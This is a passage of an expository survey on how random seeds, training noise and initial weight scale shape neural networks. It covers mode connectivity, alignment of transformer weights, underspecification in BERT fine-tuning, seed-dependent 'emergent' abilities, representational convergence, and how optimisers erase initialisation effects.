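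Stability also mattered for pruning, which removes most of a network's weights. The same researchers trained networks, deleted the smallest weights, reset the others to earlier values and trained again. The sparsest networks regained full accuracy only if they were stable to noise. A standard ResNet-20 fell 3.2 percentage points short when its surviving weights were reset to their initial values. Resetting them to values from slightly later in training made such networks stable and accurate, so the first few percent of training added something the starting weights lacked.

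Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, ran similar experiments with ResNet-20 and also compared the copies' answers. They divided the prediction disagreement between two copies by the disagreement expected if their errors were unrelated. The basin was settled within two to three epochs of a 200-epoch run. Copies that separated earlier ended in different basins and disagreed more. Copies that separated later shared a basin, but noise still led them to give different answers on some images, and they disagreed less the later they separated.

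The tangent kernel, which reflects the features the network uses, changed quickly during the unstable phase, while the barrier between copies was falling, and slowly afterwards. Fort and colleagues also trained networks normally up to some epoch, replaced them with their linear approximations and trained those. Switching after three or four epochs gave less than about a third of the error of switching at the start. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs matched a fully trained network. By then the network can behave much like a linear model, in which all solutions share one basin, so a copy made late is unlikely to end up in a different one. These changes occur together, but the measurements don't establish which of them causes the others.

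### Copies that differ by a single weight

When two copies receive different batches for the rest of training, the result depends both on how sensitive the network was at the time of copying and on all the noise that follows. Kwok and colleagues separated the two. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the starting weights, either random or from a pretrained network.
2. Train the network until step t.
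3. Make two copies and add a small perturbation to the weights of one.
4. Train both to the end with identical batches, image alterations and arithmetic.
5. Measure how far the two trained networks have diverged.

Without a perturbation, the two copies end up identical, so any difference at the end comes from step 3. Kwok and colleagues measured the size of each perturbation relative to the scale of the random starting weights. Some perturbations followed the gradient of one extra batch, as an additional training step would, and others pointed in random directions.

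The first experiments trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for about 25,000 steps. At the start of training, a perturbation of 0.01% of the initial scale was enough to produce a large barrier between the two copies. Even when only about one weight in a million was perturbed, a change smaller than the noise from ordinary hardware, the copies ended in different basins. The same perturbations had a much smaller effect when applied after about 125 steps, which is 0.5% of training, or a third of one pass through the images. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier.

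Summers and Dinneen had already observed this sensitivity to a single starting weight, and the newer experiment shows how quickly it declines. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 2% of training, a common practice called warm-up. The network was becoming more stable while its training steps were still getting larger, so smaller steps don't explain the decline.

The figures of 0.5% here and 3% for ResNet-20 in the earlier experiments don't conflict, because different batches push the copies apart at every step, while a perturbation does so only once. Kwok and colleagues compared the two methods directly and found that the single perturbation produced lower barriers. Their method can also detect changes after a network has begun to withstand ordinary noise, and they found that stability kept increasing throughout training. Early on, perturbations in both kinds of direction produced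 large barriers. Later the direction mattered more, so a network that is stable to different batches may not be equally stable to other changes.

Kwok and colleagues then varied the training settings. Extending the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training made the network more stable, as did a wider, shallower design with a similar number of weights. The Adam optimiser made it less stable. In the main text, they report that larger batches increase stability, in line with earlier work, and that weight decay reduces it, but in an appendix they report the reverse for both. Combining the wider, shallower design with the long warm-up lowered the barriers further, but a perturbation at the start of training still produced a barrier.

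### Is early training chaotic?

Fort and colleagues call the unstable phase chaotic, and Kwok and colleagues named their finding after the butterfly effect. In a chaotic dynamical system, small differences grow exponentially until they become large. A linear approximation shows how this could happen in training. If the loss has curvature h in some direction, one gradient step with learning rate η multiplies a small difference in that direction by 1 − ηh. Where the loss curves downwards, with h = −1 and η = 0.1, the factor is 1.1, so 100 steps multiply the difference by almost 14,000.

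Neither the measured distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. The curves for large and small perturbations also nearly coincided, whereas in the linear approximation one that started ten times as large would stay ten times as large. Early training is therefore "chaotic" only in the loose sense that a tiny change can alter the outcome.

### Starting from a pretrained network

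Many networks are pretrained in one long run, then fine-tuned from the resulting weights in a shorter run, usually on a narrower task. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Perturbations of up to 1% of the initial scale, even at the start of fine-tuning, left a barrier of 0.00 between the copies. The copies still ended 39.4 units apart after a 0.001% perturbation and 40.4 units apart after a 1% perturbation, but they were in the same basin both times. Fine-tuning in the opposite direction, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, was slightly less stable. Fine-tuning from weights taken only 0.24% of the way through pretraining was much less stable, with barriers closer to those of training from scratch.

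More pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the last version had the largest barriers. On one of these, judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, it also reached the highest accuracy after fine-tuning, 91% compared with 89% and 84% for the earlier versions, so lower stability doesn't have to mean worse performance. The researchers also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems, and it too became less stable with longer pretraining.

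The effect may not be specific to language. An image model that had received an additional round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as large as a model of the same size that hadn't. Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pretraining may fit a network so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle, but they didn't test this explanation, and they averaged each fine-tuning result over only two runs. Pretraining usually determines which basin the network ends up in after fine-tuning, but how reliably it does so depends on the model and the task.

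### Could the copies differ only in the order of their neurons?

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists two settings in which straight lines without barriers commonly appear. In the first, the networks share the early part of their training, as in the experiments above. In the second, researchers first rearrange one network's neurons to match the other's. The second setting raises an objection to all the evidence from barriers. Two runs might end on opposite sides of a barrier only because they arranged the same neurons in a different order, like the small network of the first section and its swapped twin.

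Entezari and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea in 2021. According to *REPAIR* (2022), they conjectured that sufficiently wide networks trained on the same task with stochastic gradient descent have, with high probability, no barriers between them after suitable reordering. If so, networks trained from different seeds would all lie in one basin once reordered.

*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of the conjecture. In the weaker version, reordering one network's neurons can connect it to any other network, but each pair may need a different order. In the stronger version, a single order for each network connects all of them at once. Only the stronger version places all the networks in one common basin, because under the weaker one a barrier could remain between networks B and C even after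 each has been matched to network A.

Testing this requires finding the right order of neurons, and trying every order is impossible in all but tiny networks. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) introduced practical methods, including weight matching, which pairs each neuron in one network with the neuron in the other that has the most similar incoming and outgoing weights. Because reordering one layer changes the incoming weights of the next, the method goes through the layers repeatedly until the pairs stop changing, and the result is only approximate. With these methods, *Git Re-Basin* found barrier-free lines between independently trained ResNets. It also gives a counterexample in which reordering doesn't remove the barrier, and concludes that this kind of connection comes from the training procedure and isn't guaranteed by the network's design.

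Matching lines up the dominant directions of the networks' weight matrices, according to a summary in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025). Kwok and colleagues point out that it generally doesn't bring the weights much closer together, so the usual intuition for why matching should work is incomplete. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) gives that intuition: if reordering makes two sets of weights nearly equal, the networks between them should give nearly the same outputs.

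Averaging can also create a barrier of its own. The average of two unrelated signals, each with variance 1, has variance ½. *REPAIR* found that this loss of variance builds up from layer to layer, until neurons deep in an averaged network respond almost identically to every input. Rescaling the neurons' activity can correct this. Part of a measured barrier may therefore come from the averaging and be poor evidence about the two original networks.

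Kwok and colleagues used weight matching to reorder the neurons in their separated ResNet-20 copies, but this did not lower the barriers between them. In earlier work, the same method had lowered barriers between networks with different random starts, even where other methods did better. Kwok and colleagues therefore think reordering is unlikely to explain why copies that started out almost identical separated, though they acknowledge that a better matching might exist. Copies with larger barriers between them also tended to have less similar internal representations, as measured by a version of CKA. For the BERT models and image transformers in the study, weight matching produced no reordering at all, so it provides little evidence about those networks.

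Comparing the networks' predictions is a more direct test. Reordering a network's neurons doesn't change its predictions, so two networks whose predictions differ on even one input cannot be reorderings of each other. The classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained made different predictions even when only the low-level arithmetic differed, which rules out the simplest form of the objection for those networks. This doesn't settle the permutation conjecture, because networks without a barrier between them can still make different predictions.

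### Better alignment in transformers

Reordering is only one of the ways to change the weights of a transformer, the design behind current language models, without changing its outputs. Each layer of a transformer reads from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its results to it. If the normalisation layers are in a suitable form, rotating this list along with all the weights that read from it or write to it also leaves every output unchanged. Swapping entries cannot undo a rotation of, say, 30 degrees. The attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, allow further changes that preserve the outputs. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that straight lines between raw weights typically fail, but often work after researchers account for such symmetries.

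Theus and colleagues learned the alignment by gradient descent. They repeatedly picked a point near the middle of the line between two networks, calculated the loss there, and adjusted one network's rotation and neuron order to reduce it. These adjustments don't change what either original network computes. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the method to larger models, included more symmetries, and adjusted both networks at once.

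| Networks | Source | Barrier without alignment | After weight matching | After learned alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformers, CIFAR-10 | Theus and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 language models | Theus and colleagues | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Large image transformers, ImageNet | Li and Shen | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1B language models | Li and Shen | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

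When Theus and colleagues restricted the learned alignment to reordering, barriers of 0.45 and 1.58 remained in the two smaller cases, so the rotations made a difference. For the largest Pythia models, with 6.9 billion weights, Li and Shen lowered the barrier from 3.74 to 0.18. Before alignment, the model at the worst point on the line typically gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability about 42 times lower than the original models do, compared with 1.2 times lower after alignment. The method worked less well on two OLMo models with 7 billion weights, where the barrier fell from 8.10 to 1.53.

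These results strengthen the caveat about ResNet-20. A failed attempt at weight matching doesn't prove that no alignment exists, and Kwok and colleagues did not try learned alignment on their copies. But the results are weaker evidence that separately trained networks learn the same thing. Li and Shen trained the alignment for up to 100,000 steps, and for the language models they used text from WikiText, the collection they also used to measure the barrier. The WikiText loss a tenth of the way along the aligned line between the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia models is about 0.3 lower than for either original. The procedure apparently improved the fit to that kind of text as well as aligning the models.

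Low barriers also appeared between models trained on different data. One model in each Pythia pair was trained on a large text collection and the other on a version of it without duplicates. The models in another pair, with 1.8 billion weights each, were trained on entirely separate collections, and alignment still lowered the barrier from 7.50 to 0.55. Li and Shen take their results as a sign that networks converge to functionally similar solutions, but their tests on other tasks limit that conclusion. The original Pythia-1B answered 84% of a set of science questions correctly, while an aligned mixture of the two Pythia-1B models answered 64% correctly, despite a barrier of only 0.23 on WikiText.

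## Do networks with the same score know the same things?

The aligned mixture of two Pythia models had low loss on WikiText but still did badly on science questions. For ordinary trained networks, too, a good score on one kind of input can be a poor guide to performance on another. Researchers usually judge a network by its accuracy on a test set, which contains examples from the same source as the training data that were not used in training. Two rules that give the same answers on everything from that source get the same score, however much they differ on other inputs.

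In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do about equally well on such a test. They distinguish this from the more familiar problem of a misleading clue in the training data, such as the ink marks doctors drew around suspicious skin lesions. A clue like that should give every network trained on the data the same defect. With an underspecified procedure, the defects vary from run to run because the seed determines the parts of a network's behavior that the data don't.

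Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so the first weeks of case counts determine only that difference. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But the first pair gives a peak with about 30% of the population infected, and the second gives about 4.5%. The starting value of D determines which forecast gradient descent reaches, just as the starting weights determined whether linear regression reached (1,1) or (2.5, −0.5).

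D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in large networks. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. Accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points between copies, yet two copies gave different answers on 16% of the test images. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, accuracy fell to 26% and disagreement rose to 51%. Part of that rise occurred because the images were harder, and networks that make more errors have more chances to disagree. But the copies' scores on ObjectNet also varied more than randomly scattered errors would explain, which was not clearly true on ImageNet. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation in accuracy was 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the ordinary test images did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones.

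### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known case comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, each with a new classifier on top, on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the network has to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started with identical BERT weights, which make up the vast majority of the network's weights, and differed only in the classifier's starting weights and the order of the examples.

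On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

Small differences in test scores can overstate how much networks differ in overall accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT on another sentence-pair task. Error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar examples. Most of the apparent difference between seeds therefore came from the particular examples in the test set. For the larger version of BERT, whose fine-tuning is less stable, almost all of the difference would remain with unlimited examples.

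McCoy and colleagues then tested their copies on sentences designed to expose the shortcut of treating one sentence as implying another whenever the first contains all the words of the second. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that relies on word overlap gets this pair wrong because the words are the same. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%.

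Every copy scored at least 93% on pairs where word overlap does give the right answer, so the copies that did better on swapped sentences were not simply answering "no" to everything. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that fit the training data equally well, so small random choices determine which one a run reaches. They expected even more variation if the pretraining also differed. D'Amour and colleagues later pretrained five BERTs separately, fine-tuned each 20 times, and found that the pretraining seed affected the results of such tests.

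The models also differed in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned them to score how similar two sentences are, and the scores correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between the models' gender associations and actual employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the run.

### Two strategies in two basins

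In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked whether the copies that used the shortcut were in a different basin from those that didn't. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples along straight lines between the weights of McCoy and colleagues' networks. They found no barrier between two networks that both did well or both did badly on the word-overlap test, but there was usually a barrier between a network that did well and one that did badly.

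Juneja and colleagues then sorted the networks by barriers alone, without using the word-overlap scores, and found two clusters. Networks in the larger cluster were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. The researchers found a similar division among networks fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions. Fine-tuning those networks for longer didn't bring the clusters together. Networks near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger cluster, but those near the middle of either cluster moved further in.

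The pretrained image classifiers in the previous section stayed in one basin during fine-tuning. Here, fine-tuning one pretrained network led to at least two basins, and the classifier's starting weights and the data order were enough to determine which one a run reached. Differences in neuron order probably don't explain the separate basins, because weight matching found no reordering that would help, though learned alignment methods developed since then might find one.

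*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes sorting networks by basin as essentially equivalent to sorting them by word-overlap score. The original evidence is a little weaker than this suggests. Networks near the boundary showed intermediate behavior, and the two clusters also differed in their ordinary MNLI scores, so the basins may reflect more than the choice of shortcut.

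### When the data allow two rules

MNLI is too varied for anyone to list all the rules that fit it. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) used artificial English sentences so that they knew exactly which two rules the network could learn. The network's task is to turn a statement into a question. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the right answer is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A hierarchical rule produces this answer by using the structure of the sentence to find the main verb. A simpler, linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

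Every training question fits both the hierarchical rule and the linear rule. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes the same question under either one. All the networks scored 100% on an ordinary test. On unfamiliar sentences that become different questions under the two rules, a network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

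The training data also contained a second task, in which the network only had to repeat a statement. Qin and colleagues changed these statements and left the questions alone, and this affected which rule the networks learned for forming questions. The effect depended on centre embedding, where one clause interrupts another, as "who doesn't sing" does above. Without any such statements, none of 50 seeds led to the hierarchical rule. When every statement to be repeated had centre embedding, most seeds did.

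With a mixture of statement types, the outcome depended on the seed. Some runs settled on the hierarchical rule and some on the linear one, and every run that became stable ended near 0% or 100% on the unfamiliar sentences. Others kept switching between high and low scores on those sentences, even though their ordinary accuracy stayed the same.

Variety had a similar effect. When the centre-embedded statements used fewer than five sentence structures, the networks learned those structures but didn't extend the rule to new ones. With 5 to 20, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. How much the seed matters therefore depends on the data, and results were most inconsistent with intermediate mixtures. These were small networks with a vocabulary of 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently.

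### Clusters and sudden jumps

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that such jumps can come from differences between seeds. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, because only some runs had learned a method that worked on longer numbers.

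Suppose that a failed run always scores 5% and a successful one 95%, and that the chance of success rises steadily with size:

| Network size | Chance of success | Most common score | Average over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 5% | 32% |
| Medium | 45% | 5% | 45.5% |
| Large | 60% | 95% | 59% |
| Very large | 75% | 95% | 72.5% |

Anyone who trains one network per size will see only scores of 5% or 95%, so the ability will seem to appear all at once. Averaging over three runs doesn't help much, because the average can only be 5%, 35%, 65% or 95%. The gradual change becomes visible only with many runs. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in the addition task, where the most common score jumped at a certain size while the average over 200 seeds and the share of successful runs rose more smoothly.

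Even an average over many seeds can jump if the chance of success changes quickly. Zhao and colleagues repeated the question-forming task with 80 seeds per mixture of statements. The average score on unfamiliar sentences rose from near 0% to about 80% once a tenth of the statements favoured the hierarchical rule. At that point, some runs still scored 0%, while others scored between 80% and 100%.

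The addition task also had a threshold in network size. The smallest networks never succeeded, and the second cluster appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. Most runs did not succeed until networks were well above this size, so a single run per size could greatly overestimate how large a network needs to be. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so they were not merely a result of all-or-nothing marking, which some researchers blame for sudden jumps.

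Larger networks don't always agree more with each other. When 90% of the statements favoured the hierarchical rule, the scores of three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%. Most of these networks followed neither rule consistently, and only a few reached 100%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. Each of these larger networks applied its rule more consistently, but the seed determined which rule.

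Fully training a large language model many times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with half a billion weights, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random ones. They did this 80 times and trained each version on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, one cluster of models scored near 0% and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All runs of a model three times as large scored at least about 25%.

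The models in the low cluster had failed to learn the answer format, so the experiment is better evidence about a narrow skill than about factual knowledge. All the models also shared most of their pretrained weights. Their overall training losses formed a single smooth cluster, so the loss did not show the split.

### What separate runs have in common

Separate runs also have a lot in common, including the order in which they learn. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from different random starts. At various points in training, they calculated the share of copies that classified each image correctly. On most images, nearly all the copies were right or nearly all were wrong. If the copies had made errors independently and been 60% accurate on average, about 60% of them would have been right on a typical image. As training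 continued, the copies learned to classify more images correctly, in much the same order.

Networks trained on different random portions of a data set also learned a common test set in almost the same order. Stronger designs learned the examples that weaker ones learned before moving on to harder ones. The shared order disappeared when Hacohen and colleagues used certain artificial images or randomly shuffled the labels, so gradient descent alone doesn't explain it. The data alone doesn't explain it either, because AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, learned the same examples in a different order. Agreement between the trained networks also fell as the test images became less like the training images, though it stayed above chance.

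Some individual neurons also recur across networks. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared the neurons of five GPT-2 models with different seeds on 100 million tokens of text. Between 1% and 5% of the neurons had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs, and most of these had a clear interpretation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that such neurons appear early in training, that over 80% of them keep their counterparts from one stage to the next, and that removing them significantly raises the models' prediction loss. The models may hold the same information even where their neurons don't match, because several neurons in one network can together do what a single neuron does in another.

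Networks can also develop similar large-scale structures in different ways. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps the internal structure of four language models trained in the same way from different seeds. All four maps had a similar overall shape, including a protrusion that the researchers named the "spacing fin". The fin went through a distinctive stage of growth in two of the models but not in the other two. The researchers studied only one of the four in detail and don't know what caused the difference.

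### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if their designs, training data and tasks differ. The networks may be converging on one shared model of reality. If brains use such a model too, larger networks should also match recordings of brain activity more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out to test this prediction.

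Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images. They gave the images to one network and the captions to another. For each image, they listed the k images with the most similar activations in the first network, and they did the same for its caption in the second. Their score, the average overlap between the two lists, was higher for more capable language models. They also reported that the trend was very weak when they used CKA instead.

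Raw similarity scores can also rise by chance. Larger networks have more layers, for example, so a search for the best-matching pair of layers is more likely to find a high score. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly paired inputs. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend in CKA then largely disappeared, but the trend in shared neighbours remained. The distances between neighbours did not become more similar in the same way. More capable networks therefore agree more on which inputs are close together, but not on how close they are.

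Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also question the neighbour lists in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a dog may just be the other dogs. In a larger collection, a short list requires much finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement collapsed as the collection grew unless they lengthened the lists in proportion. They also found that agreement between image and language networks stopped rising for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) instead reports that this agreement keeps rising if the captions are clean and informative. Even so, image and language networks remain much less alike than two networks of the same kind.

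Part of the dispute is about what the hypothesis means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations can't converge to the target Huh and colleagues describe, a probability distribution over events in the world, because such a distribution isn't a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the measured similarity may come from accidental correlations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes the more modest approach of describing what two models share by listing the similarity tests they pass. Overlapping neighbour lists would then be evidence only of coarse agreement. For example, two copies of BERT could group sentences by topic in much the same way and still differ in how they treat "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

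### Shared mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

Networks trained on the same data agree most reliably on ordinary inputs, on which of those inputs are easy, and on the broad groups that inputs fall into. They agree least on which rule to follow when the training data support several. But they sometimes agree on unfamiliar inputs too. McCoy and colleagues also tested pairs such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor", and all 100 copies scored between 0% and 4%. In the question-forming task, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule when the data contained no centre embedding. If the data and the pretrained weights strongly favour one wrong rule, the copies will agree on the wrong answer however many are trained.

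## How quickly does training erase the starting weights?

The copies of BERT in the last section shared almost all their starting weights. When a network trains from scratch, all its weights start at random values, and an engineer chooses how large those values are. This scale is a single number, so researchers can set it precisely and check after training whether it still makes a difference.

Das and colleagues built a measure on this idea. They multiplied the random starting weights by a scale σ, trained networks from several seeds at each scale, and averaged the seeds' test accuracies to get A(σ). Initialisation memory is the gap between the best scale and the worst:

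memory = max A(σ) − min A(σ).

If the average accuracy is 85% at one scale, 80% at another and 70% at a third, the memory is 15 percentage points. The memory depends on the whole training procedure, including the rule for choosing which version of the network to keep. Das and colleagues kept the version with the lowest loss on 10,000 images set aside for validation.

### Fitting the data without losing the start

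In their main experiment, Das and colleagues trained 6,250 copies of ResNet-9, a nine-layer image classifier, on 40,000 images from CIFAR-10. They tested five optimisers, 25 scales from 0.1 to 2.5 (1 is a common default) and five batch sizes from 16 to 256, with ten seeds for each combination. The optimisers were plain SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam, AdamW (Adam with a separate weight decay) and Muon, which adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole. Every run lasted 300 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and gradually fell to 1% of that. Even the starting rate is very low for SGD, and they chose it as a diagnostic setting, not as a good way to train.

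With batches of 128, plain SGD reached an average test accuracy of 85.0% from the smallest starting weights and 58.6% from the largest, and the memory was 26.5 points. Training accuracy averaged at least 99.5% at every scale, so the networks looked nearly the same on the training data. The memory was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Adam had no weight decay in these runs, so decay can't explain the difference from SGD.

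The rule for choosing a version of the network doesn't explain it either. At the end of training, the SGD networks from the smallest and largest scales scored 85.6% and 61.2% on the validation images, while the Adam networks scored 88.5% and 86.3%. Adam closed much of the gap between scales after fitting the training data. Its networks from the largest scale rose from 79.9% when they first fit the training images to 86.3% at the end, while the corresponding SGD networks rose only from 59.5% to 61.2%.

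Training that preserves more of the starting weights' influence can still be more accurate if those weights happen to be good. With batches of 16, SGD from the smallest scale reached 88.1% on the test images, while Adam got between 82% and 85% from every scale. The selection rule explains part of that gap because it picked very early versions of the Adam networks, but SGD was still about a point ahead on the validation images at the end of training.

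Deeper networks had similar spreads for a different reason. With SGD and batches of 128, the spread was 24.2 points for a 56-layer network and 20.4 for a 110-layer one. Much of the 56-layer network's spread came from a failure to train, since it classified only about 61% of its training images correctly when its starting weights had the largest scale. By contrast, ResNet-9 fit its training data but did badly on new images.

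### Why scale matters in a network that cancels it

These networks use batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each neuron's activity to a standard average and spread over the current batch. If all the weights in a normalised layer double, the normalisation cancels the doubling and the output stays the same. Two networks whose weights start at scales 0.1 and 2.5 can therefore begin as almost the same function.

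They train very differently, though. One reason, given by Li, Lyu and Arora (2020) in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, is that doubling the weights of such a layer halves the gradient. The same learning rate then produces a step half as long, and because the weights are twice as large, their direction turns only a quarter as far. Starting weights 25 times as large turn 625 times more slowly, so the network from the largest scale trains as if its learning rate were far smaller.

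The gradient is also always at right angles to the weights, because moving in their direction only rescales them and doesn't change the loss. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step of size η with gradient g increases the squared length of the weights by η²‖g‖². Suppose the weights have length 5, the gradient has length 1 and η is 0.001. One step takes the squared length from 25 to 25.000001. If the gradient stayed that large for all 93,750 steps of a 300-epoch run with batches of 128, the squared length would reach only 25.09.

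The length would stay constant under gradient flow, as a² − b² does in the two-weight model of the second section. SGD with a low learning rate follows gradient flow closely enough to leave the length nearly unchanged. Das and colleagues saw this in the trained networks. Larger starting weights led to larger final weights under SGD, while Adam, AdamW and Muon brought the weights towards a similar size from all starting scales.

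### Three clocks

Epochs turn out to be a poor unit for measuring how fast the influence of the start fades. Das and colleagues propose three running totals instead, which they call clocks. With η for the learning rate at each step, b for the batch size, λ for the strength of weight decay and Σ for a sum over all steps so far, they are:

- (1/b)Ση² for the noise in SGD
- λΣη for weight decay
- Ση for adaptive methods such as Adam

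In the two-weight model, a plain gradient step changes a² − b² by only η²g²(b² − a²), because the terms proportional to η cancel. Here η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the loss with respect to the output ab. Random batches add noise to g with variance inversely proportional to the batch size, so the noise contributes a change per step that scales with η² divided by the batch size.

Weight decay doesn't depend on this small remainder. It shrinks a² − b² directly, by a factor of about e^(−2λΣη) in total.

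Adaptive methods give each weight its own multiplier. If the multipliers are α for a and β for b, then a moves by −ηαgb and b by −ηβga. The terms proportional to η in the conserved quantity's change no longer cancel, and their sum is −2ηgab(α − β). With a learning rate of 0.001, a term in η is a thousand times as large as one in η² when the other factors are similar. The third clock therefore measures how far an adaptive method can move the conserved quantity, which may grow or shrink because the change can have either sign.

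Adam alone doesn't always erase the influence of the starting weights. Das and colleagues trained the two-weight model from a = 1 and b = 6, where a² − b² is −35. Adam with the full data moved a² − b² to about −27, where it stopped changing because the gradient vanishes once the model fits its target. With random batches, the individual gradients stay nonzero even at the best fit, and Adam eventually brought a² − b² to about zero. SGD also brought it to about zero when successive batches had the targets 0, 1 and 2.

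### Reading the clocks against the results

To test SGD more thoroughly, Das and colleagues raised its learning rate without adding weight decay. The table shows the resulting spreads in test accuracy alongside the SGD clock values. These values are calculated as the number of steps times η²/b, ignoring the fall in the learning rate during each run. Including that fall would multiply all six values by about 0.38.

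| Starting learning rate | Batch size | SGD clock | Spread across scales (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 0.01 | 128 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 470 | 4.5 |

The spread falls as the clock value rises, with one small exception. The settings at 4.7 and 7.3 have similar spreads despite a tenfold difference in learning rate and an eightfold difference in batch size. Three rows (the two with a learning rate of 0.01 and the last one) come from a single seed, so small differences mean little. The networks in the last row fit only 90.8% of the training images on average, and none classified more than 82.0% of the test images correctly, so that much noise reduced the spread without producing good classifiers.

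The clock also explains why longer training barely narrowed the spread. Das and colleagues ran SGD at a constant low learning rate for 5,000 epochs instead of 300, with one seed at each of five scales. With batches of 16, the spread was 21.9 points, compared with 22.8 after 300 epochs. With batches of 128, it stayed at about 26. By the same arithmetic, the clock had reached only 0.78 with batches of 16 and 0.012 with batches of 128. Reaching 4.7 at a constant learning rate of 0.001 would take 30,000 epochs and about 1.9 million epochs, respectively.

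Weight decay works much sooner. With batches of 128, its clock was 0.94 both at a learning rate of 0.001 with a decay of 0.01 and at a learning rate of 0.01 with a decay of 0.001. The spreads were 18.5 and 17.4 points, respectively. The spread was 0.9 points at a clock of 4.7 and 0.3 points at a clock of 9.4, where the learning rate and the decay were both 0.01.

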